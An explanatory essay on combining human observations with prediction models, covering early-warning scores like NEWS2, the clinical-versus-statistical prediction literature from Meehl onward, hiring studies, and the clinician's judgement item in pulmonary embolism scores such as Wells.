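# Using what people observe as inputs to a prediction model instead of letting them override it

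## Inputs, overrides and what the person knows that the model does not

A prediction model uses recorded facts about a case to estimate how likely an outcome is, such as a death on a hospital ward, a loan default or a missed court date. Some models are short point scores that a nurse can add up on paper, and others are programs fitted by computer to very large sets of records. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 estimate that over 60% of people in the United States live in places where judges consult such a model before deciding whether to release a defendant ahead of trial. The model is usually used alongside a person who often meets the patient, borrower or defendant and notices things that are not in any database. An institution can let that person act on those observations by overruling the model, or ask the person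 to record them so that the model can use them along with its other inputs.

Nurses in many British hospitals keep a running score of how ill each patient is. The Royal College of Physicians published the current version, NEWS2, in *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). According to the Royal College of General Practitioners' guide *NEWS2 score for assessing the patient at risk of deterioration*, the score adds up points for six measurements: breathing rate, blood oxygen, temperature, systolic blood pressure, pulse and level of consciousness. A higher total means a greater risk that the patient will die or need intensive care.

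Suppose that a patient's total is 3, which is low, but the nurse is worried because he has stopped complaining about the food and his wife thinks he is not himself. These observations are **private information**, which is what a person knows about a case that is not in the data the model uses. They stay private in this sense as long as the score does not include them, even if the nurse has told colleagues and written them in the notes. The man's pulse is a **model input**, a piece of data that the model weighs by a fixed rule to produce its prediction. If the nurse decides that he is in danger whatever his total, that is an **override**, a person's decision to replace the model's output with their own judgement.

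NEWS2 leaves room for such a decision. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), a nurse who finds a total between 1 and 4 decides whether the patient needs closer watching or more senior help. At 5 or more, the nurse must inform the medical team at once. The nurse's discretion can therefore only increase care. It also doesn't change the score, so a patient who scored 3 still has a 3 after the nurse has called for help.

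Whoever designs a score decides which of a nurse's observations become inputs and which remain private information. The National Early Warning Score already includes level of consciousness, which a nurse judges by talking to the patient, and its 2017 revision added new confusion. Some hospitals have gone further and added a box for "nurse is worried".

### Collecting the data and combining them

Making a prediction involves collecting the relevant facts and then combining them into one estimate. In **mechanical combination**, a formula or algorithm combines the facts and gives the same result each time. In **clinical combination**, a person combines them in their head, whether that person is a doctor, a loan officer or a judge. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty comparisons of experts with formulas in a 1954 book, and these and later comparisons have mostly favoured the formula.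 But when an expert does worse than a formula, the result does not show which step went wrong. The expert may have collected facts that the formula lacks and then combined them badly.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, give a small mathematical example of an expert who predicts worse than an algorithm but knows something it doesn't. Let the outcome be *Y* = *X* + *U* + noise, where *X* is in the records and only the expert can see *U*. The algorithm predicts *X*, the best prediction it can make. The expert sees both quantities but reduces each to its sign and adds the two signs, with some random error from mood or fatigue. For some distributions of *X* and *U*, the algorithm predicts far better than the expert, even after the most favourable rescaling of the expert's numbers. Yet the expert's answer still contains information about the sign of *U*, which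 no algorithm working from *X* can recover. The natural remedy is to get the sign of *U* from the expert and let the formula combine it with *X*.

More commonly, people see the model's estimate and combine it with their own information themselves, and the results are often disappointing. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) note that people routinely fail to gain from a model even when it carries a useful signal. They trace part of the difficulty to people not knowing how good their own information is compared with the model's. In their analysis, the gain is safe when the person's errors and the model's are negatively correlated, so that the model tends to err high where the person errs low. Liu and colleagues describe a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised over 30 months whether judges saw a pretrial risk score. Seeing the score made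 a negligible difference to their decisions overall.

Liu and colleagues sort settings where a person works with a model by whether the two have different information and whether the person must keep the final say. Where the information is the same and the person doesn't need the final say, they expect automation to do better. Where the information differs, they discuss ways to divide cases between the person and the model, or to tell the person how far to trust their own judgment and the model's. Most of this treats the person and the model as competing forecasters. If the person's observations are used as inputs to the model instead, the person has to notice and report things but does not have to forecast.

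### When a report adds something

To tell whether a report helps, we need a measure of how well a model predicts. The **c-statistic**, also called the AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared how well six deterioration scores predicted a move to intensive care or a death on the ward within 24 hours, using 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system. NEWS2, which a nurse can add up by hand, reached 0.831. A machine-learning score called eCART reached 0.895, though the paper lists an affiliation with AgileMD, a clinical software company, and an independent comparison would carry more weight. The Epic Deterioration Index, a proprietary AI score and the most widely available of its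 kind, reached 0.808, which is lower than NEWS2.

**Calibration** is agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the outcome occurs. If a hundred patients each get a predicted risk of 20%, about twenty should deteriorate. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Halving all of a well-calibrated model's probabilities would make them too low, but the c-statistic would stay the same because the ranking would not change.

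The **incremental value** of a human observation is how much it improves prediction beyond what the model's other inputs already give. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) formally defines the reverse, the value of an AI's information to a person who already has their own. Its analysis implies that an AI can become more accurate and still add almost nothing, if it improves at what the person already knew. Similarly, a nurse whose worry followed pulse and blood pressure perfectly could judge risk well but would add nothing to NEWS2, which already includes both. An observation can also be worth more beside the score than alone. For example, a nurse's report and the score may together justify calling the intensive care team when neither would by itself.

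A person's input is useful to a model only if it still helps predict the outcome once the model's other inputs are known. Alur and colleagues test for this. Their null hypothesis is that, given the recorded data *X*, the expert's prediction *Ŷ* is independent of the outcome *Y* (*Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*). The test pairs cases whose recorded data match, decides at random whether to swap the expert's two predictions within each pair, and repeats this random swapping a thousand times. If the expert was only reacting to the recorded data, with some noise, the shuffled predictions should do about as well as the real ones.

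One study compared doctors' admission decisions with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a sum of points from nine patient characteristics, for 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. Taken as predictions of who would need urgent treatment, die or come back within 30 days, the doctors' decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time, and would have caught 98% of the patients who had one of these outcomes, against 99% for the doctors. But the study also matched 1,000 pairs of patients with identical data on all nine characteristics. In 44 pairs, the doctors had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. In 42 of those 44, it was the patient the doctors had admitted.

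That is strong evidence that the doctors had information missing from the score, with two qualifications. First, being in hospital may itself make urgent treatment more likely, which would make the doctors' judgement look better than it was. The study reduces this problem but does not remove it, since a separate specialist usually decides on the treatment and a return visit counts as a bad outcome. Second, the score uses only nine items. They do not include whether a patient takes blood thinners, which a doctor can ask. A larger model with access to prescriptions might include that as well, at least for patients whose records are complete. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) therefore frames the practical question as whether human judgement improves the best algorithm that is feasible in a given setting. The answer can change with the setting and the budget.

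What a person can add to a model's prediction can also vary from patient to patient. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) look for groups of cases that an algorithm cannot tell apart and check whether people can distinguish the cases within each group. They find that human judgement improves on the algorithm in some groups, even where the algorithm is more accurate on average, and that one can identify these groups in advance.

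### The nurse's flag in numbers

If a well-calibrated model gives each of 1,000 patients a 20% risk of deteriorating, 200 will deteriorate and 800 will not. A 20% risk is high for a ward but plausible, since in the data of Edelson and colleagues, 17.3% of the readings above eCART's moderate-risk threshold came within a day of a death or a move to intensive care. If a nurse flags 60% of the patients who will deteriorate and 10% of those who will not, 120 flags will be correct and 80 will be false.

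Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the risk after a flag as

0.20 × 0.60 / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 60%.

Of the 800 patients without a flag, 80 deteriorate, which is 10%. The flag has split one group with a 20% risk into two, with risks of 60% and 10%. The model alone gave everyone in the original group the same number, so it could not rank them and its c-statistic within the group was 0.5. Adding the nurse's flag raises it to 0.75, without the nurse having to estimate a probability.

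The model stores the flag as a fixed weight, multiplying the odds by six when there is a flag (60% divided by 10%) and by four ninths when there is none. The percentages must come from patients who already have the same model score. If the nurse flagged 30% of both kinds of patient within that group, the risk after a flag would stay at 20%, however well the flags did across the whole ward. Ward-wide figures can also make the risk too high. If the nurse flags only 5% of stable patients across the ward, because most of them look well, the multiplier becomes twelve and the model would give a risk of 75%. That counts the same evidence twice, once through the vital signs and once through the nurse's reaction to them.

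Suppose the flag now triggers a response, such as a visit from a doctor within the hour. Nurses have a new reason to use it, and they begin to flag 30% of the stable patients. They need not be lying, since a nurse who is slightly uneasy may reasonably raise a flag to bring a doctor. There are now 120 correct flags and 240 false ones, so the true risk after a flag is 120 out of 360, or 33%. With its old weights, the model still predicts 60%. It also predicts 10% for patients without a flag, whose true risk is 12.5%. Across the whole group, it predicts 280 deteriorations, but only 200 will occur.

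The flag is still useful. Within the group it gives a c-statistic of 0.65, and a model refitted to the new behaviour would be calibrated again, though it would separate patients less sharply. The damage occurs because the model's weight for the flag stayed fixed while the flag's meaning changed. **Strategic reporting** is changing what one reports to get a preferred result from the model, and the uneasy nurse is a mild case of it. Liu and colleagues class such behaviour under Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

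A second effect can look much the same in the records. Suppose the nurses do not change their habits, but the doctors who answer the flags prevent half of the deteriorations. Then only 60 of the 200 flagged patients deteriorate, or 30%, and a hospital that refits its model on this figure will wrongly conclude that the nurses have become less reliable. Outcomes among flagged patients are not enough to distinguish the two effects, but the number of flags is, since it stays at 200 in this case and rises to 360 when the nurses' habits change.

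### The broken leg

The standard case for keeping an override comes from Meehl, otherwise a leading advocate of formulas. He imagined a formula that predicts very well whether a certain professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. An observer who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

The example works because the fact is rare and decisive, and no form had a place for it. Something that happens once in 100,000 hospital stays would turn up only three or four times even in the Yale New Haven data, too few to estimate a weight from, supposing someone had thought to record it. On the ward, the equivalent might be a patient who tells the nurse that he has just swallowed a month's supply of his heart tablets. His vital signs are still normal, so his total is 0 and the chart specifies a check every twelve hours, but nobody would want the nurse to wait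 that long.

"He looks grey" differs from a broken leg because nurses see it every day, so a hospital can count how often it comes before a deterioration and give it a weight. It also doesn't settle the matter. In the worked example, the flag leaves a 40% chance that the patient will be fine, and calculating that figure correctly requires the model's 20% estimate. A nurse who treats every such impression as a broken leg is back to combining evidence in their head. It would be sensible to use recurrent, uncertain observations as inputs and keep the override for rare facts that nearly decide the case, though people may well disagree during a night shift about which is which.

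There are two other reasons to keep an override. The first is that some models are poor. In an outside evaluation that Liu and colleagues cite, the widely used Epic Sepsis Model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while alerting on 18% of all hospitalized patients. The second is that people may change the inputs if they cannot override the output. Liu and colleagues report that child welfare caseworkers sometimes manipulate what they enter to get the result they want from the algorithm, because the system leaves them no other way to use their discretion. If this happens generally, abolishing the override would move overriding into the data, where it is harder to see and makes the model worse for everyone else.

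### Three questions for the evidence

A doctor's **gestalt**, an overall impression given without a scoring rule, may track the outcome closely and still add nothing to a prediction model that already has the same information. Testing whether it adds anything requires data that record the impression, the model's other inputs and the outcome for the same cases. In one such analysis, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), human decisions contained information that each of several image-recognition models lacked, and each model contained information that the human decisions had not used.

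Testing whether people report differently once a model uses what they say requires evidence from settings where reports have consequences, ideally with a rule change that lets researchers compare behaviour before and after. Records from before the model went live cannot show this, however many there are, because nobody then had a reason to distort a report.

New kinds of data can leave people with less to add, because private information is whatever the model lacks. A field for blood thinners would reduce the emergency doctors' advantage, and a camera or a microphone might reduce it further. A model can also use **passive capture**, inferring a person's concern from traces of their work, such as tests ordered or notes written, without asking them, but this still depends on somebody having been worried.

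## Psychologists' ratings combined by formula, 1954 to today

The idea that people should observe and a formula should combine their observations came out of an argument about whether statistics apply to individuals. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that they do not. Even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he said, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending. He is certain either to reoffend or not to, and anyone who knew all the causes in his case could predict which. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill replied to this kind of argument in 1952 that if each patient is unique, doctors cannot learn from earlier patients either. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, quotes both men and places Paul Meehl between them, somewhat nearer to Hill.

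Meehl worked as a psychotherapist and did not think a table could replace one. Soon after his 1954 book, he said in his presidential address to the Midwestern Psychological Association that the clinician has powers that are practically impossible to duplicate, because he is an organism like his client. But he did not expect clinicians to show those powers in straight prediction. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) restates his rules for comparing clinicians with formulas. Both must work from the same data, and the researcher must guard against a formula that fits one sample by luck, for example by checking it on new cases. The data can be of any kind, including interviews and life histories, but the outcome must come from a short list, as when predicting whether a prisoner will break parole. Meehl left open-ended questions to the clinician.

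Clinicians won none of the comparisons in Meehl's book, after correcting for a statistical error in the one study he had scored in their favour. In one early comparison, the formula used only psychiatrists' impressions. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe a scale that Wittman built in 1941 to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Its 30 items ranged from the duration of the psychosis to whether the patient's character was "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic". Wittman set the weights by judgement from earlier studies, and the psychiatric staff made their own prognosis at a conference before treatment. The scale was right for about 81% of the 343 patients and the staff for about 45%, averaged across five outcome groups weighted by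 size. Grove and Meehl suspect that the staff's true accuracy was even lower, since a staff meeting also judged how the treatment had turned out.

### Sawyer's grid

Meehl's rules separated the collection of facts from their combination, but the early studies mixed the two in every possible way. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Sawyer sorted 45 of them by both steps. His grid looked roughly like this:

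| How people got the facts | A person combines them | A formula combines them |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement, as in an interview | The interviewer predicts from an impression | The interviewer's ratings go into an equation |
| Tests or records | A psychologist reads the test profile and predicts | The scores go into an equation |
| Both | A psychologist studies scores and interview notes | Scores and ratings go into one equation |

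Sawyer added two hybrids. In one, a person sees the formula's prediction and can override it when making the final prediction. In the other, the person's own prediction becomes one more input to the formula.

Combination by formula did better in each row. Equations using human ratings predicted better than human impressions but worse than equations using test scores, and equations using both did best. Sawyer concluded that clinicians might contribute most by supplying judgements in a standard form for a formula to combine. The tallied studies had different subjects, tests and outcomes, so the differences between rows are much less secure than the difference between columns.

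### The pathologists and the biopsy slides

A cleaner test needs the same people to supply both the ratings and the overall judgement. Hillel Einhorn ran one in 1972 on Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then usually fatal. Pathologists rated patients' biopsy slides on nine features they considered relevant, then rated overall severity. Einhorn compared the feature ratings and the overall ratings with how long the patients had lived.

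Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports that the correlations between the doctors' overall ratings of the 193 patients and survival time were all virtually zero, and some were in the wrong direction. A formula that used the doctors' nine component ratings did predict survival. Dawes and colleagues, describing the same study, call its accuracy modest but statistically significant. The doctors' component ratings of the slides therefore contained useful information that was lost in their overall ratings.

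Einhorn fitted the formula to survival time, whereas the doctors rated severity, which is slightly different. But that difference is a weak defense of severity ratings that had no relation at all to how soon patients died.

Dawes concluded that experts are much better at selecting and coding information than at integrating it. He compared them to chess grandmasters, who consider no more moves than other experts do but know which ones to look at. The formula that combines the information can be crude. At the University of Oregon, he tried to predict how highly the faculty would rate graduate students, using an entrance exam score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college. Weights fitted by regression gave a correlation of 0.38 when he tested them on new cases, and simply adding the three standardised numbers gave 0.48. The admissions committee's average rating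 had a correlation of 0.19, but that figure is shaky because only 23 of the 111 students had usable committee ratings.

Observers' ratings are not always useful, though. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of 743 parole decisions in Pennsylvania, in which interviewers rated each prisoner's prospects on four- or five-point scales. About a quarter of the parolees failed within a year, and no rating had a correlation above 0.06 with any outcome. Three items from the record (offence type, number of convictions and breaches of prison rules) together reached 0.22. Among parolees convicted of new crimes, the interviewers' rating of "assaultive potential" correlated 0.27 with the seriousness of the crime, but a yes-or-no item on past heroin use correlated 0.45. No formula could have used these interviewers' ratings to predict failure well. Einhorn's result therefore shows what is possible when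 skilled observers rate features they have learned to see, and an institution has to check how well each rating predicts the outcome before relying on it.

### 136 studies, and the trouble with interviews

William Grove and four colleagues published the largest count of such comparisons in 2000. They searched for every study in English since the 1920s that compared human with mechanical prediction of health or behaviour, and found 136, with 617 separate comparisons. They counted a study as favouring one side only if the gap was at least about as large as 60% against 50% correct, or a correlation of 0.57 against 0.50. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly level and 8 favoured the clinicians. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate.

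The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. Grove and Meehl looked for something the eight exceptions had in common, such as a field or a type of expert, and found nothing. They attributed the exceptions to chance and to the clinicians' extra data. Experience and professional training made almost no difference to how well people did against the formula.

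The clinicians did relatively worse when the data included a clinical interview. A 1943 study by Sarbin suggests how this happens. College counsellors predicted first-year grades after interviewing each student and reading a thick file on them. Sarbin compared their predictions with those of an equation that used only the student's aptitude test score and high school record, which the counsellors also had. The counsellors did about as well as the equation for women and clearly worse for men.

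An interview can fail in this way either because it contains nothing useful or because the interviewer gives it too much weight. Dawes and colleagues mention the second possibility, that irrelevant facts distract people. Grove's result does not settle which explanation is right, or whether a short set of interview ratings would help an equation, because it concerns people who heard the interview and then made the whole prediction themselves.

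In *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), Ægisdóttir and colleagues reached a similar but milder conclusion about mental health practitioners, finding statistical methods somewhat more accurate across 67 studies. According to Recht, statistics did better in 52% of their strictest set of 48 comparisons, clinicians did better in 10%, and the two were about equal in 38%.

### Clinicians' guesses as the only data

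If people observe well but combine their observations badly, a formula that uses only their small judgements should predict fairly well. Dana and Thomas (2006), in *In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction*, tested this in two studies. They drew on a neglected part of Meehl's book to argue that a clinician supplies information that a table of past frequencies can neither capture nor outperform.

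In their first study, they built prediction models with several variables, using only clinicians' speculations as data, and compared them with regression models fitted to statistics. The models built on speculation performed well in the comparison. This matters most where an institution has too few past cases to estimate a variable's weight, because an expert's belief about how that variable relates to the outcome can be used instead.

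Their second study compared two ways of using the same kind of judge. In one condition, the judge made a holistic prediction of the outcome. In the other, the judge made a set of smaller judgements, and a rule combined them without further input from the judge. The holistic predictions were less accurate. This result is similar to Einhorn's, and together the two studies support a division of labour in which experts are indispensable for making the smaller judgements but a rule combines them. Dana and Thomas take this position, seeing no ethical reason to resist explicit mechanical rules for socially important decisions while also saying that nobody can replace clinical expertise.

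### Hiring

Employers collect many human judgements of job candidates through interviews and "assessment centres", where assessors watch candidates do simulated work tasks. A group of managers often then discusses the results and picks someone. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues pooled 25 samples from 17 studies that compared this sort of holistic decision with a formula. They included only comparisons in which the formula used no facts that the experts lacked.

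| Outcome | Correlation, formula | Correlation, expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Training results | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

For an employer who hires 30% of applicants, they estimate that combining the data by judgement loses about a quarter of the gain in good hires that the selection system would otherwise bring. The experts making these judgements knew the jobs and the organisations.

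The figures in some rows are less certain than they look. Kuncel and colleagues corrected the formulas for overfitting, and under the strictest correction the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though it never reversed. The expert figure in the last row comes from only 161 students. In one sample of 38 students, faculty ratings correlated 0.74 with later achievement, compared with 0.54 for the formula.

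A few of the samples come close to testing human ratings alone. In one from 1982, with only 47 people, an equal-weight sum of scores from structured interviews and assessment centre exercises correlated 0.39 with training performance, compared with 0.30 for the assessors' overall judgement. In another, with 141 people, an equal-weight sum of the exercise ratings correlated 0.28 with job performance, compared with 0.16 for the judgement of the assessors, who had also seen the candidates' cognitive ability scores.

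### Why summing up goes wrong

Kuncel and colleagues explain the gap with the lens model. A researcher records the cues a judge saw, then fits one equation that predicts the judge's ratings from those cues and another that predicts the real outcome from them. The comparison shows that judges give the cues the wrong weights and apply those weights inconsistently, for example by counting one candidate's work history heavily and the next candidate's hardly at all.

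Judges' inconsistencies mostly don't improve their predictions. An equation that imitates a judge's average habits usually predicts better than the judge does. Dawes reports that this held for 26 of 29 clinical psychologists diagnosing psychosis or neurosis from a personality test. The one published exception he knew of concerned 43 loan officers predicting bankruptcies, who got 74% right against 72% for the equations that imitated them. Another researcher reversed that result by rescaling the financial ratios.

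In the research that Kuncel and colleagues review, judges typically add little or nothing beyond a straightforward weighing of the cues. But these studies use cues that the researcher has recorded and given to both the judge and the formula. They provide little evidence about information that only the judge has, so they don't conflict with the finding that emergency doctors could distinguish between patients with the same bleeding score.

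Dawes and colleagues report that the formula always predicted better when it and the clinician had the same data. Exceptions occur when the clinician has more data, particularly in medicine. In one, an intensive care doctor predicted better than APACHE II, a severity score for intensive care patients, but the doctor had examined the patient and the score did not include what he noticed. Dawes and colleagues suggest putting such observations into the formula. They add that a later version, APACHE III, predicted better than doctors did who would survive to leave hospital.

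Dawes and colleagues say that experts who saw a formula's answer and could change it did worse than the formula alone in the few settings where anyone had tried this. In one experiment, researchers correctly told people that the player from the higher-placed team won baseball's Most Valuable Player award 70% of the time, then asked them to pick the winners. Following the rule every time would have given 14 correct answers. People who knew more about baseball and people who knew less both averaged fewer than 14, and the more knowledgeable group did worse, apparently because they used the rule less often.

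### Is the contest rigged?

Recht does not dispute the record. He argues that it follows almost by definition from the way Meehl set up the contest. Suppose that a judge scores predictions by their average penalty, and that a predictor must give the same number *p* to all cases with the same recorded data. Let *q* be the share of those cases in which the outcome occurs, and let *S* be the penalty, which depends on the prediction and on whether the outcome occurred (1) or not (0). The average penalty for the group is

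*q* · *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) · *S*(*p*, 0).

The best *p* therefore depends only on *q* and the penalty. If the penalty is the squared error, the best *p* is *q*, the rate in that group. Agreeing to this scoring means accepting that the best predictor is a statistical one, and if the future resembles the past, counting past cases will come close to it. The choice of metric thus settles in advance which procedure is best, which Recht calls "metrical determinism". The contest also covers only questions with a few possible answers and machine-readable data. He concludes that the game is rigged because "we organized the problem to be mechanical".

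The algebra is right, but it only compares predictors limited to the same recorded data. In the nurse's flag example, predicting 20% for every patient gives an average squared error of 0.16, and no other single number does better. A person who uses the flag to predict either 60% or 10% gets 0.12. So under the scoring Recht describes, someone with private information can beat the best possible formula that lacks it. Most of the clinicians in Grove's 136 studies had extra information, yet clinicians beat the formula in only eight, a result the scoring rule did not guarantee.

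The formulas in these studies were also often far from the best possible. Wittman assigned weights by judgement and Dawes used equal ones. Researchers had to run the comparisons to learn that a rough sum would beat a trained professional, because this does not follow from the algebra.

Meehl also answered the argument about averages. A clinician who says that a case is different can be right, as with the professor's broken leg, and being right often about such cases will raise the clinician's average. Meehl proposed counting how often clinicians succeed when they feel this way, and ignoring the feeling if their record is still worse than the table's. It is hard to see what else an employer or a hospital could do with a claim to special insight. Recht has a stronger argument that doctors and judges often weigh benefits that no scored outcome includes. A judge may release someone for reasons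 unrelated to the risk of reoffending. That is a good reason to keep a person in charge of the decision, but it does not improve the person's estimate of the risk.

The restriction to machine-readable data is the part of Recht's argument that bears most on human inputs, and he partly answers it himself. He grants that a clinician may be needed to observe and record a patient's behaviour or facial expression. A rating makes such an impression machine-readable, and Wittman's scale did this with some of the vaguest notions in psychiatry. Recht also notes that language models can now process detailed health records, so the range of machine-readable data keeps growing.

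He says medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades although they lose their accuracy within years, and the same worry applies to ratings. Kuncel and colleagues answer a similar objection about hiring by arguing that the dimensions of managers' jobs have hardly changed since the 1950s and that a weighted sum keeps most of its accuracy unless a weight changes sign. That may well be true of managers, but patients and treatments change faster, so a hospital that uses ratings would have to keep checking them against outcomes.

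Observing cannot always be cleanly separated from combining. Einhorn's pathologists gave nine component ratings and an overall rating that was useless for prediction, yet each component rating also required them to judge a pattern of cells. Dawes and colleagues ask whether a "gestalt characteristic" should count as an input to a formula or as the clinician's own act of combination. They leave the question open, noting that nearly every input involves some human processing. In practice, one can enter the overall impression into the formula alongside the components and measure how much it improves the prediction. It probably added almost nothing for the Hodgkin's slides, but that result comes from one group of pathologists and one disease.

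## The doctor's judgement inside the Wells score for lung clots

When doctors suspect a lung clot, they already enter their overall judgement into a formula along with more specific findings. The Wells score, which dates from 2000 and comes from Canada, adds up points for seven items. Six are facts about the patient, such as a fast pulse or recent surgery. The seventh is the doctor's own view that a lung clot is the most likely explanation for the symptoms, and it carries 3 points, as many as any other item. A few scores in other fields also include a doctor's judgement, such as some that use a doctor's estimate of how long a patient with advanced cancer will live.

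### The clot, the scan and the blood test

A pulmonary embolism is a blockage in an artery of the lung, usually by a clot that formed in a leg vein and broke loose. *D-dimer Testing in Pulmonary Embolism with a Focus on Potential Pitfalls* reports roughly 60 to 120 cases a year per 100,000 people and lists the main symptoms as chest pain, breathlessness and fainting, all of which have many other causes. *Accuracy of physicians' intuitive risk estimation in the diagnostic management* (van Maanen, Martens and colleagues, 2023) reports that only 10% of patients with an embolism have the classic combination of breathlessness, pain on breathing in and coughing up blood. An embolism can kill, so doctors look for it in many people who turn out not to have one.

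A CT scan of the lung arteries usually shows whether a patient has a clot, but it requires an injection of contrast dye and a dose of radiation. Zhang, Rameau and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Pulmonary Embolism Risk Assessment Using the Wells Criteria*, cite a 14% risk of kidney damage from the dye and a lifetime risk of radiation-induced cancer of up to 2.76%. Doctors order far more of these scans than they used to. Roy, Friou and colleagues (2021), in *Derivation and Validation of a 4-Level Clinical Pretest Probability Score*, report that diagnoses have risen only slightly as a result, with no clear benefit to patients.

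The D-dimer blood test can make the scan unnecessary. D-dimer is a fragment that remains when the body breaks down a clot, and a level below about 500 µg/L makes an embolism unlikely. A high level is much weaker evidence that there is one, because infection, pregnancy, cancer, injury and old age also raise it.

The risk that remains after a low result depends on how likely the embolism was beforehand. Roy and colleagues multiply the odds of an embolism by 0.08 for a result below 1,000 µg/L, and by 0.01 for a result below the stricter, age-adjusted limit. They treat a remaining risk of 2% as safe. A patient with a 20% risk has odds of 0.25, so a result below 1,000 lowers the odds to 0.02, or a risk of about 2%. For a patient with a 65% risk, the same result would leave a risk of about 13%, and only a result below the stricter limit would bring it under 2%. A doctor therefore needs an estimate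 of the risk before reading the test, and the scores provide one.

### One patient, four scores

| Wells item | Points |
|---|---|
| Signs of a clot in a leg vein | 3 |
| Alternative diagnosis less likely than embolism | 3 |
| Pulse above 100 | 1.5 |
| Surgery in the past four weeks, or three days or more of immobility | 1.5 |
| Earlier clot in a leg or lung | 1.5 |
| Coughing up blood | 1 |
| Active cancer | 1 |

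In the common two-level version, a patient with more than 4 points goes straight to a CT scan. A patient with 4 or fewer has a D-dimer test first, and a normal result ends the testing. The doctor's opinion alone can't send a patient straight to a scan, but it can when combined with any item worth 1.5 points.

A 45-year-old woman, for example, had her gallbladder out three weeks ago. She now has sudden chest pain and breathlessness, a slight fever, a pulse of 92 and a normal oxygen level. Her legs look normal, she is not coughing up blood, and she has never had cancer or a clot. The operation gives her 1.5 points. One doctor thinks a chest infection is the better explanation and leaves the total there. Her D-dimer comes back at 380, and the doctor rules out an embolism without a scan. Another doctor thinks an infection would not have started so suddenly and adds the 3 points. Her total is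 then 4.5, so she has a scan without the blood test first.

The revised Geneva score has no item for the doctor's opinion. It gives 1 point for being 65 or over; 2 each for recent surgery or a leg fracture, active cancer, and coughing up blood; 3 each for an earlier clot, pain in one leg, and a pulse of 75 to 94; 4 for a swollen leg that hurts along the deep veins; and 5 for a pulse of 95 or more. Both doctors would give this woman 5 points, a moderate risk, and order a D-dimer test.

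YEARS, a shorter rule that researchers derived from the Wells score, keeps three items: signs of a leg clot, coughing up blood, and the doctor's judgement that embolism is the most likely diagnosis. Every patient gets a D-dimer test, and the cutoff is 1,000 for patients with none of the three items and 500 for the rest. Roy and colleagues' own score, 4PEPS, has 13 items and also keeps the doctor's judgement, which counts for 5 points.

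| Score | Total if the doctor thinks embolism less likely | Total if the doctor thinks it most likely | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells | 1.5 | 4.5 | D-dimer test first, or straight to a scan |
| Revised Geneva | 5 | 5 | Nothing |
| YEARS | 0 | 1 | D-dimer limit of 1,000 or 500 |
| 4PEPS | 1 | 6 | D-dimer limit of 1,000 or 500 |

If the patient's D-dimer is 380, Wells is the only score under which the doctor's opinion determines whether she gets a scan. If it is 700, the opinion matters only under YEARS and 4PEPS, because she would be scanned under Wells and Geneva whatever the doctor thought.

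The item's wording also affects the score. Zhang and colleagues award the 3 points when an embolism is at least as likely as any other diagnosis, while YEARS and 4PEPS require it to be the most likely one. A doctor who considers embolism and pneumonia the two leading diagnoses, and equally likely, would answer yes to the first version and no to the second.

### How much the opinion adds

Van Maanen and colleagues pooled 16 studies in which doctors had judged, for 20,770 patients, whether an embolism was the most likely diagnosis. Doctors said yes for 47% of them. An embolism was found in 28.8% of the patients with a yes and 9.1% of those with a no, so the judgement is informative but far from sufficient on its own. By the pooled estimates, doctors said yes for 74% of the patients with an embolism and no for 61% of those without, which gives a c-statistic of about 0.68.

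The threefold difference is not enough to show that the doctor's opinion adds information to the score, because patients with a yes also had more cancer, recent surgery and leg clots, which the formula counts separately. But van Maanen and colleagues found a similar ratio whether patients had none, one, or two or more of the other Wells items, so the opinion seems to add something beyond them. Another score, 4PEPS, supports this. Roy and colleagues fitted it by regression to 5,588 patients, and the doctor's opinion had the largest coefficient, 1.860, compared with 1.009 for a painful or swollen leg. With the other twelve items held constant, a yes multiplies the odds of an embolism by about 6.4.

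Part of the judgement item's apparent accuracy may come from how the studies found embolisms. *How Accurate Is Gestalt Alone for PE?* (Mathews, 2023), a summary for emergency doctors, reports that some studies used the item in a rule that guided care, while others recorded it only for research. Where a yes led to a scan, the scan also found small clots that might otherwise have been missed.

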